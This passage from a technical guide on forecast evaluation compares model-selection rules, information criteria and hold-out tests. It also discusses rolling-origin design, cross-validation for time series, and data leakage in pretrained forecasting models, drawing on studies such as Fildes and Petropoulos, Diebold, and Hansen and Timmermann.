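- Best on average: take the method with the lowest validation MAPE averaged over horizons 1 to 18, and use it for every horizon.

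They applied the rules to every possible pool of 2 to 12 methods, 4,083 pools in all. For each pool, they compared selection series by series with two simpler strategies. One was to pick a single method for all the series, and the other was to average the forecasts of every method in the pool. They scored accuracy by the median absolute percentage error, averaging the errors within each series and then taking the median over the series. Adding up their results for pools of different sizes gives the share of pools in which each rule beat the simpler strategies:

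| Selection rule | Beat a single method for all series | Beat the average of the pool's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Best fit | 20% | 35% |
| Best one-step forecast | 61% | 80% |
| Best at the matching horizon | 54% | 88% |
| Best on average | 94% | 96% |

Selection by fit did worst in both columns, and selection by average accuracy did best. The right-hand column is better for comparing the rules, because the average of a pool's forecasts is the same whichever rule the forecaster uses. The 4,083 pools overlap heavily and all use the same 998 series, so they are far from independent tests, and the percentages are less decisive than they look.

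The differences in accuracy were also small. Across all the series, the typical median error was 7.2% for selection by average accuracy, 7.4% for a single method and 7.6% for the average of the forecasts. Choosing the best method for each series with hindsight would have given 5.3%. Selection by average accuracy achieved only about a tenth of that possible improvement on a single method. No rule could achieve all of it, because part of any hindsight advantage is luck.

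Two features of the design may make fit look like a worse predictor of later accuracy than it is. Selection by fit used squared errors, while the other rules and the final test used percentage errors, so the comparison changes the error measure as well as the data. Selection by fit also had no penalty for extra parameters, so its failure does not show that AIC or BIC would have failed.

Fildes and Petropoulos slightly overstate the case when they call selection by fit "uniformly ineffective" compared with the rules that use validation data. In the quarter of the series where the methods' ranking changed least from one origin to the next, selection by fit beat a single method in 59% of pools, compared with 55% for the one-step and matching-horizon rules and 71% for selection by average accuracy. It still did worst of the four rules when compared with the average of the forecasts.

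### Why averaging over horizons can help

The matching-horizon rule did not win because it had few past forecasts to use at long horizons. A forecaster who needs a figure for 18 months ahead would naturally look at past forecasts for 18 months ahead, but at month 90 each series had only 25 eighteen-step validation errors for each method, compared with 42 one-step errors. Those 25 also overlap, because forecasts from neighbouring origins miss many of the same surprises, and the 42 validation months contain only two separate stretches of 18 months.

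The shop's second year is an extreme example, with only one error at each horizon. A matching-horizon rule would choose the drift model for horizons 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8, and the naive forecast for horizons 3, 6 and 9 onward. Most of this switching between the two is surely noise.

Averaging across horizons reduces the noise in comparisons between methods. Suppose one method is truly better by 1 percentage point at every horizon, and the measured difference at each horizon has normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. A forecaster who looks at one horizon picks the better method 69% of the time. If the noise at any two horizons has a correlation of 0.5, averaging over all 18 raises this to 75%. It would be 98% if the noise were independent, but it isn't, because the same unexpected events affect errors at different horizons.

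Averaging across horizons ignores real differences between them. If one method is better by 1 point at horizons 1 to 6 and worse by 1 point at horizons 7 to 18, the average favours its rival, which is the wrong choice for the next six months. Averaging is therefore likely to work well when the same method tends to lead at most horizons, or when the validation record is too short to show where the lead changes. For the seasonal series in the study, the most accurate strategy used the matching-horizon rule with a large pool. The test also gave the averaged rule an advantage by scoring forecasts over the same 18 horizons.

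Fildes and Petropoulos also tested shorter records, using 251 monthly series from a British maker of household and personal care products. Each series had 40 months of data, and they forecast three months ahead. With only 12 or 13 validation origins, selection by average accuracy had a median error of 29.3%, which was better than the 31.4% for a single method but worse than the 27.8% for a plain average of the forecasts.

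### Where information criteria did better

Billah, King and colleagues (2005), in *Exponential Smoothing Model Selection for Forecasting*, reached a conclusion more favourable to fit. On simulated series and series from the M3-Competition, they compared choosing an exponential smoothing method by accuracy on withheld data, choosing one by an information criterion, and always using the most general method. The information criterion did best, provided it was AIC. Snyder and Ord (2009), in *Exponential Smoothing and the Akaike Information Criterion*, also report that AIC works slightly better on average than validation on withheld data.

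Fildes and Petropoulos note that the differences between the selection methods were small, and that Billah and colleagues suspected their result was due to having few validation forecasts. A noisy validation score can easily be a worse guide to choosing a model than a penalised fit that uses every observation.

The candidates also differed. Billah and colleagues compared exponential smoothing methods that are special cases of one general model, so their likelihoods are comparable and AIC has a clear meaning. The pools in the larger study mixed methods for raw and seasonally adjusted data, and no single likelihood covers them all. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. In the larger study, a long validation record was a better basis for selection than unpenalised fit, while Billah and colleagues found that penalised fit was better than a short validation record. Neither result shows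 how AIC would compare with a long validation record when the candidates are all of one type.

In his review *Exponential smoothing*, Everette Gardner compared using AIC to select a method for each series with using the damped trend for every series. The damped trend is a form of exponential smoothing in which the forecast growth gradually levels off. On the 1001 M-Competition series, it had an average MAPE of 16.2%, against 17.6% for AIC selection. At horizon 18, the figures were 21.7% and 29.0%.

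In the M3-Competition results, which use a symmetric percentage error, AIC selection had slightly lower errors on the quarterly series at horizon 1 (5.0% against 5.1%) and horizon 2 (6.6% against 6.8%). It had higher errors at every longer horizon that Gardner reports, including 14.2% against 12.8% at horizon 8, as one would expect of a criterion based on one-step errors. On the monthly series, the overall results were almost equal. Gardner describes the research on choosing an exponential smoothing method for each series as inconclusive.

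### Curves that fit alike and then diverge

All these studies forecast at most 18 periods ahead. When forecasters extrapolate much further, several curves may fit the data almost perfectly and still give very different forecasts. Growth curves for new technologies are a standard example. They are usually S-shaped, because growth starts slowly, speeds up, and then levels off as the market fills up.

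Two S-shaped (logistic) curves with ceilings of 40 and 80 telephones per 100 people can both start at 1 and reach 6.8 after ten years, staying within 0.1 of each other throughout. After thirty years, the first is at 37 and the second at 67. Ten years of data with ordinary measurement error could not distinguish them, because the ceiling has hardly begun to affect growth by then.

Young compared forecasting models of this kind in 1993. Meade and Islam tested 17 growth curves on 25 series of telephone ownership from 15 countries in *Forecasting with growth curves* (1995), scoring the forecasts on the last 10 or 11 years. In *Technological Forecasting* (1998), they sorted 29 models into three classes by when growth stops accelerating, and used both fit and stability to choose between models. On simulated data, the right class was easier to identify than the best model, so they combined the forecasts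 of several models. The combinations tended to beat the individual models.

Machine learning researchers face the same problem with neural scaling laws, which are curves that relate a neural network's loss, a measure of its prediction error, to the network's size or the amount of training data. Researchers fit the curve to small training runs and use it to predict the results of larger ones, so scale takes the place of time. Most of these curves are power laws, according to the survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025).

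Alabdulmohsin and colleagues objected in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022) that earlier work had generally reported the best-fitting parameters without checking whether the curves extrapolated. They withheld some points from the fitting and compared methods of estimating the curve by how often each had the lowest extrapolation error in image classification, machine translation and language modelling. This applies the hold-out principle to scale, and it matters most when two curves fit about equally well.

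The choice of curve still causes trouble. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns against leaving out the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of data or computing removes. With irreducible loss E, the power law is

L = E + A x^(−α)

where L is the loss, x is the scale, and A and α are constants. On a chart with logarithmic axes, the slope of this curve is −α × (L − E) / L. If half of the loss is irreducible, the slope is therefore only half of α. A researcher who fits a straight line to such a chart will underestimate the exponent α, in practice by more than a factor of two in some cases. Beyond the data, the straight line keeps falling while the true curve levels off towards E, so the forecasts for very large networks are too optimistic.

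The 2026 paper also compares how well power laws and exponential curves fit loss as a function of the amount of training data. The best power laws had mean squared errors 50 to 100 times smaller than the best exponentials, which is good evidence against the exponential over the range of the data. Fit is much less useful for choosing between two power laws with slightly different values of E because, as with the telephone ceilings, the difference matters most at scales beyond the data.

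## The case for comparing models on the full sample

Most of the studies in which hold-out accuracy proved the better guide compared it with plain in-sample fit, which makes no allowance for complexity. A forecaster can instead fit every candidate to the full sample and penalise each model for its parameters. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, argues that this is usually the better way to compare models, even though he co-authored the Diebold–Mariano test, which economists routinely apply to hold-out errors to judge whether one forecast is really more accurate than another.

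### Forecasts, models and methods

Diebold first distinguishes comparing forecasts from comparing models. He imagines two forecasts of US inflation, one from a survey of professional forecasters and one from the prices of inflation-indexed bonds, with mean squared errors of 1.80 and 1.92. Nobody can refit a survey or count its parameters, so the errors are the only evidence about which source is better. The same is true of expert judgement and of a commercial model whose owner keeps it secret. Diebold and Roberto Mariano designed their test for such cases.

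A model is an explicit account of how the data arise, such as an equation in which inflation depends on unemployment. Researchers often compare models by estimating them on the first part of the data and forecasting the rest, although they already have the outcomes. Diebold calls this "pseudo-out-of-sample" analysis. He objects to this practice but not to scoring genuine forecasts by their errors.

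Forecasters may also want to compare methods. A method is a model together with the estimation sample, estimation technique and any selection rule used to turn data into forecasts. *Advances in Forecast Evaluation* (Clark and McCracken, 2011) distinguishes a model's accuracy at the true parameter values, which could be known only with unlimited data, from its accuracy at values estimated from a sample of the available size.

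The true model does not always forecast best. In the earlier example of regressions with 2 and 10 parameters, suppose that the eight extra variables matter, and that leaving them out adds 10 to the mean squared error. The larger model is then the true one. With 40 observations, though, its expected error on new data is 125, against 115 for the smaller model, so the smaller model forecasts better. With 400 observations the errors are 102.5 for the larger model and 110.5 for the smaller, so the true model also forecasts better.

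### What splitting the sample costs

Diebold's central premise is that splitting the sample discards information. He points to the F-test, which compares the squared errors of two linear regressions over the full sample. When the noise is normal and the larger regression is correct and contains all the smaller one's variables, no other test has more power, meaning a higher probability of detecting a difference that exists. Standard full-sample tests have the same advantage in large samples for nonlinear models or other kinds of noise. He also cites the marginal likelihood, which Bayesian statisticians use to compare models. It is the probability that a model gives to all the data, averaged over its possible parameter values, and BIC approximates it in large samples.

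The Bayesian example supports Diebold less than he suggests. By the rules of probability, the marginal likelihood of observations y₁ to yₙ is

p(y₁, …, yₙ) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each factor of the marginal likelihood is the probability the model assigns to one observation given the earlier ones. The marginal likelihood therefore scores one-step forecasts with a rolling origin that starts before the first observation. It differs from an ordinary hold-out score mainly in that it includes the early forecasts and scores probabilities instead of squared errors.

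*In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability* (Inoue and Kilian, 2002), a draft of their 2005 article, examines what researchers lose by splitting the sample when they ask the narrower question of whether one variable helps to predict another at all. Economists had often found that a variable such as the dividend yield predicted stock returns significantly in-sample but not in a hold-out, and many concluded that the in-sample result was spurious. Inoue and Kilian show that both kinds of test give false alarms at the intended rate in large samples, provided that the researcher uses the right critical values and has not searched through models. The critical values of an F-test already allow for the improvement in fit that comes from adding useless variables.

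The choice then depends on power. Inoue and Kilian simulated a persistent predictor, with the hold-out starting between 30% and 70% of the way through the sample. The in-sample tests had more power at every split and strength of relation tried. The advantage was greatest for a one-sided t-test, which uses theory about the direction of an effect (for example, that an overvalued currency should fall), while a comparison of squared forecast errors ignores direction. A relation that is significant in-sample may therefore be real even if it fails in the hold-out. These results assume that relations are linear and stable, that errors are unpredictable with constant variance, and that one model contains the other.

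Hansen and Timmermann, in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, show where the power goes. They consider linear regressions that a researcher re-estimates by least squares at every forecast origin and compares by squared error. Suppose the larger model adds q variables, and the first fraction ρ of the data serves only for estimation. A Wald statistic W measures how strongly the data contradict the hypothesis that the added variables have no effect. For one-step forecasts with constant error variance σ², a large sample gives

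(smaller model's squared errors − larger model's squared errors) / σ² ≈ W(full sample) − W(first part) + q ln ρ

where the squared errors are totals over the hold-out. The left side requires a new regression at every origin, while the right side needs only the full sample and its first part. In simulations with 200 observations, the correlation between the two sides was between 0.93 and 0.98. The result assumes that the predictors' variances and covariances are stable over the sample, and that ρ stays fixed as the sample grows.

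Subtracting the Wald statistic for the first part of the sample removes evidence about the added variables. Starting the forecasts three-quarters of the way through the sample, instead of one-quarter, reduces power as much as discarding 42% of the data. Diebold (2013) concluded that, in the settings Hansen and Timmermann studied, hold-out comparisons of models lose power and bring no extra benefit.

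The term q ln ρ is negative, so it acts as a penalty on the larger model. To see how strict it is, suppose that the larger model adds one useless variable. Hansen and Timmermann show that the left side then behaves like √(1 − ρ) × (Z₁² − Z₂²) + ln ρ, where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard normal variables. This gives the probability that the larger model has the lower hold-out error by luck:

| Selection rule | Probability of choosing the useless variable |
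|---|---|
| Lowest error on the last 10% of the data | 35% |
| Lowest error on the last 50% | 21% |
| Lowest error on the last 90% | 8% |
| AIC | 16% |
| BIC with 200 observations | 2% |

As the sample grows, BIC's probability of choosing a model with too many parameters falls to zero, but the hold-out probabilities don't change if the hold-out remains the same share of the data. This fits Inoue and Kilian's other paper, *On the Selection of Forecasting Models*. According to its abstract, on the European Central Bank's page *Atsushi Inoue*, selection by simulated hold-out error will, under standard assumptions, sometimes choose models with too many parameters.

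Diebold cites an apparently contrary theorem by C. Z. Wei, that selection by rolling-origin errors eventually finds the true model. The length of the first part probably explains the difference. If it stays at n₀ observations while the sample grows to n, the penalty becomes q ln(n/n₀), which grows at the same rate as BIC's. Diebold comments that BIC also finds the true model eventually, takes less work and probably does better in small samples because it uses all the data.

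### Penalties and searching

Diebold argues that a simulated hold-out does not guarantee protection against overfitting, for which many forecasters would accept some loss of power. Researchers can compute the hold-out errors, try another model and report only the best. They can also search over the date at which the hold-out begins. Hansen and Timmermann found that searching over this date alone can raise a false-alarm rate of 5% to more than 20%. Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, warn of the same problem with the length of the estimation sample.

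Diebold's alternative is to penalise the full-sample fit with AIC or BIC. Both gave the right model the better score in the original regression example, where the eight extra variables have no effect. The more familiar adjusted R², which has a weaker penalty, ranks models by the in-sample mean squared error times n/(n − k), which is 100 for both models in that example. This estimates the noise variance well but leaves out the error added by estimating the parameters, so the penalty is too weak for choosing a forecasting model.

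In *Comment*, a reply to Diebold, Hansen and Timmermann (2015) defend hold-outs as a guard against searching through many models for one that fits well. They simulated a researcher with 50 observations who tests every combination of a few useless variables against a correct benchmark. In-sample, the chance that the best combination beats the benchmark by a significant margin rises from 5% for a single model to over 70% with 25 variables to choose from. On independent data, a researcher using four variables at a time has to try 4,845 models to have a 5% chance of such a result.

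Diebold had already softened his position. In December 2013 he wrote on his blog that it was "potentially a very big deal" that hold-outs are harder to trick. In his 2012 abstract he had denied that hold-outs were a "good" way to guard against overfitting, but in the 2015 version he wrote only that they are not "necessarily" a good way.

However, the in-sample test in this simulation is more lenient than the hold-out test. Hansen and Timmermann use the same critical value for both, but estimation error raises a useless model's score in-sample and lowers it on new data. A single useless model therefore has a 5% chance of passing in-sample and a much smaller chance in the hold-out. Raising the in-sample critical value would make the tests equally strict, and Inoue and Kilian derive critical values that allow for the number of models tried. With two candidate predictors, the one-sided in-sample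 t-test still had more power than the hold-out tests, although the F-test sometimes had less power than the rolling-origin tests.

Such corrections require knowing how many models the researcher tried, which published papers often do not report. Readers therefore have good reason to look at hold-out results, which are harder to fake. Hansen and Timmermann add that this advantage shrinks if the researcher uses a test that compensates larger models for their estimation error.

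### Changing relations, uncountable parameters and longer horizons

The premise that more data carry more information assumes that all the data describe the same relation. Inoue and Kilian defend in-sample tests even when relations change. If a variable helps to predict in only part of the sample, a full-sample F-test will generally detect this given enough data, whereas a hold-out test may miss it. But the variable may no longer help to predict. If the relation ended ten years ago, a forecaster would be wrong to use it, even though the F-test correctly detected it.

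A recent hold-out can expose such a failure, but is not guaranteed to. The abstract of *On the Selection of Forecasting Models* states that when the researcher has not modelled a structural change, both information criteria and hold-out selection may fail to choose the best candidate. Rossi (2022) points out in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* that a hold-out is also not always the best way to look for change, because in-sample tests designed to detect unstable parameters may have more power.

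Diebold accepts that hold-out errors help show when a model worked. He cites a study that used them to argue that stock returns were predictable in recessions but not in expansions. He adds that researchers should use the figures available at the time, because statistical agencies later revise most macroeconomic data, but that few do.

Diebold's preference for penalties is also limited because AIC and BIC need a likelihood and a parameter count. Some methods have neither, such as an average of several experts' and models' forecasts. For others, the count is misleading. In Tibshirani's simulations, a subset search kept about three variables but fitted noise as if it had nine. Diebold's results do not cover these methods, and his treatment of surveys and secret models suggests judging them by their forecast errors. A hold-out still loses data, because it tests versions of the method fitted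 to fewer observations than the version the forecaster will use.

The need to forecast several periods ahead is a weaker reason for using a hold-out. Hansen and Timmermann's equivalence also covers regressions fitted directly to outcomes several periods ahead, so forecasters can compare models on the full sample at the horizon that matters. AIC for an iterated forecast normally does not measure fit at that horizon, because it uses one-step errors.

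Even for a direct forecast, counting parameters may give the wrong penalty. Twelve-month forecasts from successive months overlap, so their errors are correlated, and q in the equivalence becomes a quantity that depends on those correlations. If each twelve-month error is the sum of twelve independent monthly shocks, a single constant term needs the penalty of twelve ordinary parameters, so AIC's usual 2k would be far too small. We can still compare models on the full sample at long horizons, but the right penalty takes more work to calculate than Diebold's examples suggest.

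### When to give each kind of evidence more weight

Full-sample evidence deserves more weight when the question is about a model, such as whether money growth helps to predict output. The models should have comparable likelihoods, the relation should be reasonably stable, and the researcher should disclose how many models they tried. The case is stronger when the sample is short. A shop with 24 months of sales, for example, gives up half its data if it withholds a year.

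Hold-out evidence deserves more weight when the goal is to find the method that will forecast best in practice, especially if the method has no meaningful parameter count, the relation may have changed recently, or the number of models tried is unknown. It is most convincing when someone else withheld the outcomes from the forecaster, or when the forecaster published the forecasts before the outcomes existed, because the forecaster could not have chosen a model to fit them.

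Hansen and Timmermann recommend reporting both in-sample fit and hold-out accuracy when both are available. They note that a good hold-out result is more likely to be luck if the model fits its estimation sample poorly.

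## Building a hold-out test over several horizons

A forecaster who decides to judge methods on withheld data still has to design the test, and the design can change the ranking. A test over several horizons usually has these steps:

1. Choose the horizons from the decision that the forecasts will serve.
2. Set the first forecast origin, leaving enough earlier data to fit every method.
3. Forecast every horizon from that origin.
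4. Move the origin forward and add the new observations.
5. Refit each method, or only give it the new data.
6. Repeat until the data run out, then select a method.
7. Score the selected method on a final test period that played no part in the earlier steps.

Suppose a wholesaler has 144 months of sales and needs forecasts up to a year ahead. It keeps the last 24 months as test data and compares methods on the first 120.

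### Horizons and origins

If goods take three months to arrive, a forecast for next month cannot improve an order placed today, so the wholesaler has little reason to test one-month forecasts for ordering. It also has to count the horizon from the last observation available when it makes the forecast. If it learns January's sales only in mid-February, then on 1 February its forecast for February is two steps ahead. Hewamalage and colleagues give the example of a one-day-ahead model that uses a summary of the whole day's data. Nobody can run it until midnight, so staff who work from nine to five see its forecast only on the day it covers.

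Competitions often use one forecast origin per series, which makes it easy for the organisers to keep the later values secret. For individual series, *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy* (Tashman, 2000) recommends rolling origins, re-estimated coefficients and more than one test period. According to Hewamalage and colleagues, Tashman wanted enough forecasts at every horizon and results that did not depend on one phase of the business cycle.

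With a first origin at month 60, the wholesaler forecasts months 61 to 72, then moves to month 61 and forecasts months 62 to 73, and so on. The last origin with a known outcome is month 119 for one-step forecasts and month 108 for twelve-step forecasts. Other starting points give different numbers of errors:

| First origin | Errors at horizon 1 | Errors at horizon 12 | Separate twelve-month stretches |
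|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 84 | 73 | 7 |
| 60 | 60 | 49 | 5 |
| 84 | 36 | 25 | 3 |
| 96 | 24 | 13 | 2 |

The 49 twelve-step errors overlap, like the eighteen-step errors in the study by Fildes and Petropoulos, so they contain much less information than 49 independent errors. If each is the sum of twelve independent, normally distributed monthly shocks, the average of the 49 squared errors is only about as precise as an average of 6.5 independent ones. The standard error of a method's mean squared error (MSE) is then about 55% of the MSE at twelve months, compared with 18% at one month. Comparisons between methods are more precise because the same shocks affect all of them, but the overlap reduces their precision too.

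An earlier first origin gives more forecast errors to measure but bases the first forecasts on less data. In the earlier example of regressions with 2 and 10 parameters, the eight useless parameters add 13.3 to the expected error with 60 observations and 6.7 with 120. An early start therefore makes large models look worse than they will be once the wholesaler has fitted them to all its data. *Finite Sample Weighting of Recursive Forecast Errors* (Brooks, Burke and Stanescu, 2015) proposes a framework for weighting the errors from such tests.

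### Refitting and the estimation window

When new data arrive, a forecaster can recalibrate a method by estimating its parameters again, or only update it by keeping the old parameters and forecasting from the latest observation. A forecaster who recalibrates must also choose between an expanding window, which keeps all past data, and a fixed-length window, which drops the oldest month whenever a new one arrives.

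These choices can matter a great deal at long horizons. At the end of its second year, the shop in the first example had just sold 128 units, and its drift model could give any of these forecasts for the following December:

| Procedure | Months used for the constant | Constant | Twelve-month forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update only | 1–12 | 2.00 | 152.0 |
| Recalibrate, expanding window | 1–24 | 1.22 | 142.6 |
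| Recalibrate, fixed-length window | 13–24 | 0.27 | 131.3 |

For next month, the three forecasts differ by less than 2 units.

The test should copy what the forecaster will do in practice. Hewamalage and colleagues write that forecasters usually refit exponential smoothing and ARIMA models at every origin, but retrain machine learning models only occasionally. If the wholesaler plans to refit once a year, a test that refits every month would measure the accuracy of a procedure the wholesaler won't use.

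Hansen and Timmermann (2012) point out in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation* that an expanding window makes the best use of the data if the process is stable. A short window recovers sooner after the process changes but gives noisier estimates. The choice makes little difference to exponential smoothing, which already gives old observations little weight. For a short series, the forecaster can start with an expanding window and fix its length once the window is long enough.

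### Aligning the errors

The wholesaler's 60 one-step errors cover months 61 to 120, while its 49 twelve-step errors cover only months 72 to 120. If months 61 to 71 were unusually hard to predict, they would make the one-step forecasts look worse without affecting the twelve-step results. To compare horizons fairly, the wholesaler can use either the same origins or the same target months for every horizon, but not both.

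| Design | Origins at horizon 1 | Target months at horizon 1 | Target months at horizon 12 | Errors, all horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every error | 60–119 | 61–120 | 72–120 | 654 |
| Same origins | 60–108 | 61–109 | 72–120 | 588 |
| Same target months | 71–119 | 72–120 | 72–120 | 588 |

Both kinds of alignment discard 66 errors. If all horizons share the same origins, they use the same fitted models, and each origin provides a complete twelve-month plan, but the target months still differ between horizons. Suppose a strike in month 115 makes every forecast for that month miss by 70, and all other forecasts miss by 10. Month 115 is a target only at horizons 7 to 12, so the MSE is 100 up to six months ahead and 198 beyond. The methods would seem to become less accurate after six months, even though their error for any given month is the same at every horizon.

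When all horizons are scored on the same target months, the strike affects them equally and the MSE is 198 at every horizon. However, the one-step forecasts then come from models fitted to eleven more months of data than the models behind the twelve-step forecasts. This difference matters little with 60 months or more of data but could matter a lot with 24, so neither alignment is a neutral default.

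Comparing methods at a single horizon needs no alignment, because all the methods are tested on the same months. Keeping every error is better in that case, and the R package greybox allows this for small samples. An example in its documentation has eight errors at horizon 1, seven at horizon 2 and six at horizon 3.

### How long the comparison must be

Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, simulated pairs of equally accurate forecasts and recorded how far apart their MSEs could be by chance. The table converts his results into the reduction in MSE needed for significance at the 5% level. In the last column, the errors also have a correlation of 0.9 from one period to the next.

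| Errors per method | Unrelated errors | Correlation of 0.5 between methods | Correlation of 0.9 between methods | The same, with persistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 64% | 41% | 57% |
| 20 | 54% | 49% | 29% | 51% |
| 40 | 41% | 37% | 21% | 45% |
| 80 | 31% | 28% | 15% | 37% |
| 160 | 22% | 20% | 11% | 29% |

Ashley concludes that establishing a 20% reduction typically takes more than 100 observations. If the wholesaler's methods make very similar errors, 60 one-step errors could be enough to establish a reduction of somewhere between 15% and 21%. The twelve-step errors overlap, so the last column of the table is the closest guide, and the reduction would have to be around 40% to be established. Even a method whose true advantage equals the figure in the table would reach significance only about half the time.

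One of Ashley's examples compares two models of the US wheat market over 16 quarters. One model's MSE in forecasting domestic consumption was 19% lower than the other's, and the difference was statistically significant. But both models' forecasts for one quarter of 1996 were extraordinarily far off. Without that quarter, the reduction was 15% and no longer significant at the 5% level.

The comparison needs to be long, which favours an early first origin. Searching for a favourable split is also most dangerous late in the sample. For a model with one useless extra parameter, Hansen and Timmermann find that trying every split between 10% and 90% of the sample raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 15%, and that searching only between 80% and 90% still raises it above 10%. An impressive result from a short, late evaluation period therefore deserves some suspicion, unless the researcher fixed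 the split in advance.

Searching over the length of the estimation window carries the same risk, but a researcher who tries only one length may miss a real advantage at another. Rossi and Inoue list studies of monthly exchange rates that used windows of 93, 120 and 216 months, and note that researchers commonly report results for only one length. They run the test at every length from 15% to 85% of the sample, which for the wholesaler means 18 to 102 months. They then use the largest or the average result, with critical values that allow for the search. They found stronger evidence of forecasting ability for exchange rates than earlier studies had, in several cases with short windows.

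### When cross-validation works

K-fold cross-validation scores every observation that has the necessary past values, including those in the first 60 months, which a rolling origin never scores. The forecaster divides the observations at random into, say, ten groups, fits the model to nine, predicts the tenth, and repeats this for each group. For time series this means predicting some months with a model fitted partly to later months.

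Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, show that cross-validation can still be valid for purely autoregressive models with uncorrelated errors. In such a model, each row of data consists of one month's sales and the past values that predict it, and the order of the rows does not matter. The errors are uncorrelated if, for example, the model includes enough lags. If it has too few, the errors remain correlated and cross-validation makes the model look more accurate than it is. Hewamalage and colleagues therefore recommend testing the errors for correlation first. They add that the result covers only stationary series, whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time, and that methods such as exponential smoothing need the series in order.

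Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, argues that uncorrelated errors are not enough. Suppose we leave out one month, whose sales are a predictable part μ plus noise ε, and predict it by m using a model fitted to the other rows. Averaged over the months, the expected squared error is

E(ε²) + E(μ − m)² − 2E(mε)

The first term is the same for every model, and the second measures how well the model predicts. Cross-validation ranks models correctly on average if the third term is zero, as it is for independent data. But in an autoregression, the omitted month's sales are also a predictor in the next month's row, which stays in the estimation sample. The noise ε therefore affects the fitted coefficients, which in turn affect m. The resulting bias can differ between models, although it disappears as the sample grows. Lusompa does not estimate the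 size of the bias, but suggests methods that leave out blocks of neighbouring observations.

A direct twelve-month regression violates the condition of uncorrelated errors even if the model is correct, because its errors cover overlapping periods. Random groups would put almost the same surprises in the estimation and validation data. A forecaster who wants to cross-validate at long horizons should use contiguous blocks with a gap on each side, or keep to a rolling origin.

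*Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares, 2021) tested how much the choice of procedure matters for selecting a model. It compared ten procedures on 3,111 series, mostly daily. Each procedure used the first 70% of a series to choose among 50 autoregressive machine learning models, and the best model was the one with the lowest error on the last 30%. The table gives the typical percentage by which the chosen model's root mean squared error exceeded the best model's, for one-step forecasts only.

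| Procedure | All series | Series with fewer than 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Single hold-out | 0.58% | 2.25% |
| Hold-out repeated at random dates | 0.35% | 1.40% |
| Rolling origin, expanding window | 0.28% | 1.39% |
| Rolling origin, fixed-length window | 0.34% | 1.70% |
| Ordinary cross-validation | 0.32% | 1.30% |
| Cross-validation in blocks | 0.29% | 1.34% |

The procedures found the best model only 7% to 10% of the time, against 2% for a random choice, but the models they chose instead were usually only slightly less accurate. Using a single hold-out was clearly the worst option, which supports Tashman's advice. The differences among the other procedures are small compared with the variation between series. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, ordinary cross-validation was the worst procedure for estimating the size of a model's error. It can still select models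 well, because a bias that affects all the models equally does not change their ranking.

### Overfitting the hold-out

Hansen's winner's curse also affects scores on validation data. Suppose 20 methods are equally good, and each measured error has independent normal noise with a standard error of 5%. The lowest of the 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard errors below the true value, so the winner looks about 9% better than it is. The figure would be 6% with 5 methods and 12.5% with 100. Every combination of settings the forecaster tries counts as another method.

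In practice the bias is often smaller, because many of the same surprises affect different methods. If the noise in any two scores has a correlation of 0.8, the winner of 20 looks only about 4% better than it is. But the bias grows in proportion to the standard error, so it is worse at long horizons. With independent noise and a standard error of 15%, the best of 20 methods at twelve months would look 28% better than it is. All four selection rules in the study by Fildes and Petropoulos are open to this bias, to different degrees.

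After choosing a method, the wholesaler continues the rolling origin through its 24 months of test data, refitting on the same schedule but changing nothing else. This yields 24 one-step errors and 13 twelve-step errors, enough to reveal a serious failure but too few to distinguish between methods of similar accuracy. If the wholesaler dislikes the result and tries another method, the 24 months become validation data and the wholesaler needs a new test period. Otherwise, it can refit the chosen method to all 144 months and start using it.

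### Leakage and tests on future data

Leakage occurs when a forecasting method uses information from after the forecast origin. It often happens during data preparation. If the wholesaler estimates its seasonal pattern from all 120 months and then forecasts from month 60, the forecasts use sales from the following five years. To avoid this, it has to redo the seasonal estimate, and any smoothing or rescaling, at each origin using only the data up to that origin.

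A model trained on many series together can also learn about one series' future from another. Hewamalage and colleagues warn about this in collections such as those of the M3 and M4 competitions, where the series cover different dates. The model might learn about a recession from one series and then forecast another from an origin before the recession began.

Leakage is much harder to rule out with pretrained forecasting models, which developers train on large collections of series and users apply to new series without fitting. If the training data included the wholesaler's sales up to month 120, a test that starts at month 60 would use months the model was already trained on. Public data carries this risk. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Monash archive, a forecasting benchmark, has also become a common source of training data.

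The safest remedy is to test forecasts of values that do not exist yet. LiveHouse-TS is a live benchmark that collects new observations from 15 public sources, covering subjects such as weather, river flow and financial prices. Wen and colleagues score each model only on values released after that model joined the benchmark. Because models join at different times, the team compares them over a common period, or in pairs on only the tasks both attempted. They also list two other live benchmarks from 2026, TS-Arena and Impermanent, which each cover a single subject area.

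The first results cover eight pretrained models and four classical methods on ten data sets. On three benchmarks with fixed historical data, Chronos-2 ranked first among the pretrained models, followed by TiRex and TimesFM-2.5. On the live data, Moirai-2.0 and Toto-1.0 led, while Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 fell to near the bottom of the pretrained models. These rankings use the continuous ranked probability score, which scores the range of predicted outcomes and their probabilities. TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2 were still the best two on the live data by root mean squared error.

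Wen and colleagues attribute the reversal largely to how well the models handle changing data, but the live and fixed benchmarks also contain different series, so their evidence does not isolate that cause. The live ranking was also unstable, with the lead passing between Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS in four consecutive weekly rankings by the same probability score. A live test prevents leakage, but it needs as many errors as any other hold-out, and at long horizons these take years to collect. If the wholesaler started today, it would need five years to obtain 49 twelve-step errors from monthly origins.

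## Averaging errors over bands of horizons

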